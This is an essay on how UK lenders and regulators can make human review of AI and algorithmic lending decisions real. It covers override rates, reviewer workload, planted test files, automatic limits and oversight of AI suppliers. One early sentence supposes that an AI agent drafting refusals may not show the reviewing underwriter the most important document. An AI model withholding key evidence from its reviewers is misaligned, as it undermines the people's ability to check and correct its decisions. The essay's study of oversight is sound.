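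Courts provide evidence from real decisions. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on judges who receive an algorithm's assessment of a defendant's risk. In the first randomised trial, judges followed the algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time, and showing them the recommendations had no clear overall effect. In another study, a minority of judges did better than the algorithm. Green's review also mentions an exception, a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Human review can therefore be a real check when the people doing it are good at it.

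None of these experiments tested staff who approve the work of the AI agents that banks were adopting in 2026. An underwriter who approves a score has one number to question, but if an agent has collected the documents, assessed affordability and drafted the refusal, she has more places to look for an error, and the agent may not show her the most important document.

### The same override rate, two different reviewers

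Firms often cite the override rate, the share of decisions that reviewers change, as evidence that they really check the machine's output. Green criticises reliance on this measure.

Suppose the lender's model makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. A reviewer catches 100 of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 95 correct ones, so she overrides 195 in total. A second reviewer doesn't read anything and overrides 195 cases at random. Because 5% of the decisions are wrong, about 10 of the 195 he overrides will be wrong.

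| | Reviewer who reads the cases | Reviewer who picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions overridden | 195 | 195 |
| Override rate | 1.95% | 1.95% |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 100 | about 10 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 95 | about 185 |
| Wrong decisions remaining | 495 | about 675 |

A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell these two reviewers apart. She would need to know what share of each reviewer's overrides were right (51% for the first and 5% for the second) and what share of the model's errors each one caught (20% and 2%). Both figures require someone to find out the correct answer for a sample of cases, including ones the reviewer did not override.

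The first reviewer does check the decisions, but the number of wrong ones falls only from 500 to 495. Whether she is worth her salary depends on which errors she fixes and which she introduces. If she approves 100 good applicants who were wrongly refused, and her 95 mistakes are small loans to people who narrowly missed the criteria, customers may be much better off. If those 95 borrowers can't afford their loans, she may have done more harm than good.

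A low override rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping either. If only 20 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, a perfect reviewer would override 0.2%. If a manager demanded a higher rate, staff would overturn more decisions to satisfy her, as the second reviewer does.

This is also a difficulty with the reasoning in the SCHUFA case. A high refusal rate for people with low scores is good evidence that the score has great influence, but it doesn't show whether anyone thought about the cases. A careful bank might still agree with a very accurate score almost every time, and frequent departures from it might be careless.

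### Volume and time

Reading a refused application properly might take six minutes, so an underwriter who did nothing else in a 35-hour week could read 350. A lender that refuses 7,000 applications a week would need 20 underwriters to review them all. If it had only two, they could spend 36 seconds on each refusal, which is too little time for even a conscientious underwriter to read it properly. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that human overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

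*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* measured how time pressure affected people searching for target items in images of bags. Accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high time pressure. Most of the drop came from missed targets, with a smaller increase in false alarms. Participants were also slightly less accurate with an automated aid than without one. Searching an X-ray image is a different skill from reading a loan file, but a hurried underwriter could plausibly overlook problems too.

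A senior manager can do this calculation before she approves the system, and an investigator can do it afterwards. If the staffing allowed 36 seconds a case, she would struggle to argue that she believed every refusal was getting a proper review.

### The system's accuracy

As a model becomes more accurate, its reviewers have fewer errors to find. If one decision in 20 is wrong, an underwriter who reads 350 cases a week will come across 17 or 18 errors. If one in 1,000 is wrong, she will come across one about every three weeks, even if she reads everything. Most of her effort will seem wasted, and she may reasonably conclude that her review isn't needed.

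In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 laboratory study, people responded faster with a highly reliable aid than with a less reliable one. They may have checked its advice less, or they may have found good advice easier to confirm. They were fastest with no aid, perhaps because considering advice takes time. A lender may therefore be wrong to assume that human review takes almost no time.

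Trusting a reliable system becomes dangerous when the system stops being reliable. The lender's model worked well for six months before the faulty update, long enough for an underwriter to learn that its refusals were sound. On the morning after the update, that experience was a poor guide, and nothing on her screen would have shown that the model had changed. It would have been sensible for her to relax while the model worked well, so her attention would have been lowest when the lender most needed it.

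### The cost of disagreeing

An underwriter can usually approve the machine's output with one click, but rejecting it may mean writing a justification and finding a colleague to countersign it. If this takes ten minutes and her target is 60 cases an hour, each override puts her ten cases behind. She would have to be fairly sure the output was wrong before overriding it seemed worthwhile.

The personal risks are lopsided for an employee who reviews a model's lending decisions. If she overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the lender has a bad loan that she approved. If she approves a wrongful refusal, probably nobody ever finds out. She can protect herself by agreeing with the model, even when she suspects it is wrong.

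Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's view that reviewers should not fear a penalty for overriding a system, and that firms should look into reviewers who routinely agree with it. These measures work only together. An underwriter who is questioned for agreeing too often and penalised for disagreeing has no safe choice, and will probably do whichever her boss is less likely to notice.

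The head of consumer lending may never have met this underwriter, but she or her deputies set the hourly target, approved the override form and decided how bad loans affect an underwriter's appraisal. If those arrangements left the underwriter no practical choice but to agree with the machine, the signature is weak evidence that anyone reviewed the case, and the head of lending could have known that.

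## What could make oversight more than a signature?

The most useful proposals would give the senior manager evidence that a system is failing and the means to act on it. Others would change the regulators' rules or put AI suppliers under direct oversight. Most of these proposals have little direct evidence from automated lending, so the case for them rests largely on past failures, practice in other fields and some arithmetic.

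### Information that could reveal a failure

Suppose the lender's head of consumer lending gets a weekly report on how many applications the model handled, how quickly, and how many borrowers have defaulted. The report would not reveal wrongful refusals. A better report would include refusal rates for each main group of customers, the errors a second reviewer found in a sample of past decisions, and the time underwriters spent on each review.

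Mills similarly wants firms to keep testing systems after launch and to have controls that detect when a system moves outside its expected bounds. Kirk, Toms and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warn in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) that just asserting that a person is in the loop is unlikely to satisfy the regime. They advise firms to document what that person should do, when he or she can intervene, and how to escalate a problem.

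Refusal rates show where something has changed, but not whether the refusals were wrong. A second reviewer can establish that if they work from the original documents without knowing the first decision. A review time of four seconds is strong evidence of a bad review, although no review time can prove that a review was good.

More figures also mean more false alarms. If the lender tracks 40 groups and normal variation triggers an alert for each one week in 20, the manager will get two false alarms a week and may soon stop reading them. If she is alerted only when the same group triggers an alert two weeks running, she will get a false alarm about every ten weeks, assuming that one week's variation doesn't affect the next. Waiting the extra week would have meant about 350 more wrongful refusals, which is a lot, but far fewer than 6,000.

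Review times are also easy to manipulate because an underwriter can leave a file open while she does something else. The manager should use them to find impossible workloads, not as a target.

### Known errors in the queue

Airport security screeners rarely see a real weapon, so some airports use software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. A lender could similarly add files with known errors to its underwriters' queues, and an underwriter who was rubber-stamping would catch none of the errors.

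Five test files among an underwriter's 350 cases a week would give her something to find even when the model rarely makes mistakes. The manager could also use them to estimate what share of errors the reviewers catch, which can't be worked out from the override rate. Five files are too few to judge one person, but a team of 20 would get 100 a week. If the team caught 60, its true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%.

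But the lender can only plant errors it has thought of. Before the faulty update, probably nobody would have planted a file with missing dividends. Old complaints and other lenders' failures would suggest more errors to plant, but the score would still mainly measure how well reviewers catch familiar errors. The score is useful anyway, because reviewers who miss familiar errors are unlikely to catch new ones.

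Test files can also expose a badly designed check. If all 20 underwriters miss an error because their screen shows only total income, the fault is in the screen, which the manager can change but the underwriters can't.

Underwriters who fear failing the test might play it safe by overturning correct refusals. The lender should therefore also plant refusals it knows are correct, and tell staff that some files are tests.

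### Limits, updates and the power to stop

An automatic limit suspends a system when its results cross a set threshold, even if nobody has noticed a problem. Kirk and colleagues, the Skadden lawyers, regard such controls as a minimum for any model that affects consumers. The best evidence comes from trading, where Citigroup's hard blocks stopped more than half of the mistaken order. But a limit is useful only while it stays tight, so anyone who loosens one, as Citigroup's staff did, should have to give a reason and set an end date for the change.

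A limit could suspend only the model's power to refuse self-employed applicants, rather than stop the whole model. The model refuses about 1,000 of them a week, and deciding those cases would take three underwriters.

Another proposal would require independent validation before a supplier's update goes live. The PRA already expects certain banks to have their models independently validated, and the proposal would extend this to other lenders and to every significant update. TSB's decision to test only one of its two data centres is a good argument for it.

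But some suppliers update their systems every few weeks, and delaying a security fix can be more dangerous than installing it untested. A sensible rule would let lenders install urgent fixes immediately and require them to run tests within days, but make them hold back changes that affect decisions. When the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the lender could hold back an update only if the contract let it keep using the old version. Mills also points out that one-time validation often handles problems such as drift poorly, so the lender would still need to monitor the model afterwards.

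Even a manager with excellent information may not want to stop a profitable system. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2021) compares the problem with the 2008 crisis, when senior managers struggled to understand the risks of complex financial products but had little reason to stop selling them, because the profits increased their pay and reputation.

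A firm could give the head of lending written authority to pause any model in her area and set aside money for the staff who would take over its work. Her bonus might still depend on how much the model saves, so the chief risk officer should have the same authority.

The opposite danger is that a nervous manager will stop the model whenever a figure looks odd. The chief executive could have the power to restart it, but should have to record why. If the restart then harmed customers, the record would show who made the decision.

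### Guidance or a safe harbour

Detailed guidance would give the industry the clarity it has asked for about reasonable steps. A safe harbour would go further by barring the FCA from sanctioning a manager who had taken a set of steps it had published. The American defence for securities supervisors works roughly like this, but Australia's list of steps is open-ended, so taking them does not guarantee protection.

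The main benefit of a safe harbour would be certainty. The regulator already has the burden of proof, but that may not help a manager until she has spent years under investigation. If she qualified for the safe harbour, she could show that at the start. She would also know that doing the listed checks would protect her, which might make it easier to persuade the board to pay for them.

The risk is that managers would do only what was on the list. A list designed for scoring models would probably omit the steps that matter for an AI agent that collects documents and drafts refusals.

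The FCA could reduce these problems by making protection depend on results. For example, a manager might qualify only if her reviewers had caught a minimum share of planted errors in the last quarter. The protection could expire after two years unless the FCA renewed it, and exclude anyone who had ignored a specific warning. But each condition would make the safe harbour less certain and so less attractive. Lawyers would argue, for instance, about what counts as a specific warning.

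Detailed guidance with worked examples is probably the better first step. The FCA can correct it more easily, and it already gives some protection to managers who follow it.

### Pay that depends on later outcomes

A firm could hold back part of a manager's bonus for several years and cut it if her systems turn out to have harmed customers. This would go further than Australia's rule, which already requires firms to defer some executive pay but ties the cut to the executive having failed in a duty.

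In the earlier example, an independent test cost the manager £10,000 of her bonus and saved her £7,000 in expected losses from investigations and sanctions. If £80,000 of her deferred pay also depended on the model, and there was a one in ten chance without the test that serious harm would come to light before the firm paid her, a test that halved that chance would save her a further £4,000. The test would then be worth ordering. These figures are also invented, but they show how deferred pay can change a decision when sanctions are rare.

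The study of nineteenth-century New England bankers supports the idea that people take fewer risks when their own money is at stake. But a careful manager could lose her bonus through bad luck, and a careless one would have a new reason not to look for harm, because she would keep her bonus if nobody discovered a wrongful refusal.

The firm could partly solve this by basing the cut on errors an independent reviewer finds, and by reducing it if the manager reported the problem herself. Buckley and colleagues suggest that AI regulation might need a blame-free way for organisations to learn from failures and improve. That would suit honest mistakes, but a manager who never examined her system should not benefit from it.

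### Due diligence, explanation and review committees

Buckley and colleagues argue that regulators are badly placed to control AI from outside, because firms know much more about their systems than regulators do. They would have regulators make named managers explicitly responsible for AI and impose duties that nobody could waive. (Appointing a dedicated AI senior manager is a separate idea.)

Before a firm bought or deployed a system, the manager would have to carry out due diligence by assessing the system's characteristics and mapping the data it uses, including gaps, bias and poor quality. While the firm used the system, someone would have to be able to explain its functions, limits and risks. The level of detail and the audience would depend on the risk. At the lender, a data map might have recorded that self-employed people's income often includes dividends, which would have made the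 supplier's format change look more dangerous.

The paper also proposes independent review committees with experts from several disciplines. Such committees have a mixed record. Axon, which makes body cameras for police, accepted its ethics board's recommendation not to use facial recognition in them for the time being. Other committees had less effect, and the paper cites a report that Google quietly disbanded one after disagreements. A committee is more likely to influence decisions if the manager has to give written reasons for rejecting its advice.

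Committees could also let managers return to the old excuse that a decision was collective. Buckley and colleagues answer that the committees would only advise, leaving responsibility with management and the board. That is the right division, but a manager could still cite the committee's approval as evidence that she took reasonable steps, so an investigator would need to find out what she had told the committee.

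They also consider the more basic objection that if regulators can't control AI, senior managers who don't build it can't either. They reply that personal liability gives managers a strong incentive to improve their controls, and that an off switch can deal with unexpected behaviour. The incentive helps only where better controls are possible, because it can't produce an explanation of a model nobody can explain. The off switch is a better answer because it works even when nobody understands the fault, provided someone notices the harm.

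Buckley and colleagues would still hold the manager and the board responsible for any harm if the controls failed. If that means punishing a manager who did everything she reasonably could, their proposal goes further than British law and is unfair.

They accept that too much liability could drive good managers away from AI, and that individual responsibility could make managers less inclined to watch their colleagues. They therefore suggest combining individual responsibility with some collective duties, continuing education and recognition for good conduct. A collective duty would suit a system shared by several departments, where each may assume that another is monitoring it. It should not replace individual duties, or managers could again avoid responsibility by blaming the group.

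### Shared testing

If 50 lenders rent the same model, a manager at each has to find out how it treats self-employed people, and some won't have the staff to do it. Mills recommends that the FCA's AI Lab develop the ability to assess models and systems with firms, developers and researchers, and publish what it learns. The regulator would then not have to rely on what firms and suppliers say about their own systems. He wants the lab to concentrate on new kinds of model before firms build them into their core operations.

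A manager might treat a good result from the Lab as proof that the model was safe for her own customers. Fifty lenders relying on the same test would also all miss the problems it missed. Mills says the Lab should not become a certifier. This keeps responsibility with the firms but makes the Lab's work less useful to a small lender that can't do much testing itself. The Lab could help by stating which customers and tasks its tests left out, so each lender would know what it still had to check.

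### Direct oversight of suppliers

Regulators can supervise some suppliers directly through the critical third parties regime, which took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) explains that the regulators can then gather information, assess the supplier's resilience, and make and enforce rules for it.

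The Treasury has designated nine suppliers as critical third parties so far. The first four, companies in the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle groups, came under oversight on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury announced five more: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Microsoft and Google also supply AI, but the oversight covers only specific services important to the whole financial system.

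In January 2026 the Treasury Committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the first four designations and said there "may come a time" when the government needs to consider specific AI firms. The Treasury intends to designate only a small number of suppliers. The EU designated 19 in its first round, in November 2025.

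Better data could strengthen the case for designating AI companies. New rules on reporting incidents and third-party suppliers start on 18 March 2027, and the FCA's *PS26/2* (2026) confirms that the regulators will use the information to recommend designations.

The regime is mainly about keeping services running, but a lending model can run without interruption while refusing the wrong people. Pinsent Masons' *FCA: AI providers could face UK financial services regulation* reports that the FCA interprets the regime more broadly, so that oversight could extend to data bias and robustness where the financial system depends on a common AI model. Even under that interpretation, a supplier whose mistake affected one lender's 6,000 applicants would be very unlikely to qualify.

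Managers could also be tempted to check a supplier less once it is designated. HSF Kramer notes that the Treasury has stated that designation implies no judgement about the quality of a supplier's services and that firms remain accountable for their outsourcing. The regime may help managers most by getting them more information. According to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*, one of the regime's aims is for designated suppliers to share the information firms need to manage their risks.

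### The regulatory perimeter

The regulatory perimeter separates activities that need the FCA's authorisation from those that don't. Mills found that about 26% of consumers would trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, although many don't realise that they may have little or no formal redress if the advice goes wrong. He recommended that the FCA review the use of these tools within three to six months of his July report. Depending on what it found, the FCA could change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or change nothing.

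In the longer term, he wants the FCA to consider asking for broader powers. These include powers over critical third parties that extend beyond systemic problems, and more direct use of the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the government regulate a particular activity without requiring full authorisation.

Unlike the critical third parties regime, this proposal could make a named person at the company that built the model answerable to the FCA for the first time. If an AI company needed full authorisation to give financial advice, the SM&CR would normally apply to it, and it would need senior managers of its own. But the review is about tools that consumers use directly, so it would not necessarily affect a company that only supplies a model or data to a lender.

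Authorisation could also make these tools worse or less available for the many people who can't get advice elsewhere. Only about 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice. Regulating particular activities would be less drastic than requiring authorisation for a whole general-purpose tool, but the senior managers regime might not apply.

### What remains for an observer?

At the observer level, the head of consumer lending can be held accountable for what the model may decide, what evidence she receives about it, when it stops, and what she does when the evidence is bad. Nobody at that level sees individual decisions, so it wouldn't be reasonable to blame her for failing to read a particular refusal.

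At a large lender, she might never have read individual applications anyway. Losing the underwriters matters more, because some of them would have noticed that self-employed applicants' incomes looked wrong. The lender would have to re-examine samples of applications to catch some of the problems the underwriters would have caught.

Sampling can show how often a model fails, but it won't catch every failure. If reviewers properly examine 300 random decisions and find no errors, the lender can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. With 10,000 decisions a week, that could still mean almost 100 errors. Suppose 100 of those decisions concern applicants from a small group, and the model gets half of them wrong but makes no other errors. There is more than a one in five chance that the 300 files will include none of the mistakes. The manager therefore has to choose which groups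 to sample separately, and she can fairly be asked why she left one out.

The lender could also have a second AI system check every decision. This would avoid the problem of small samples, but if both systems used the same data, the checker might also treat a £12,000 salary as the applicant's whole income. The manager would need people to test the checker with known errors, and the checker should have access to the original documents.

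None of this guarantees that a particular applicant gets the right decision, so applicants would still need their right to contest a refusal.

If the manager can't get reliable evidence about a model or can't stop it, she should not let it work at the observer level. She could let it approve loans that meet strict limits and send every proposed refusal to an underwriter who has enough time to read it. The lender would lose some of the savings it expected from automation, and the manager might have to defend the expense to the board.
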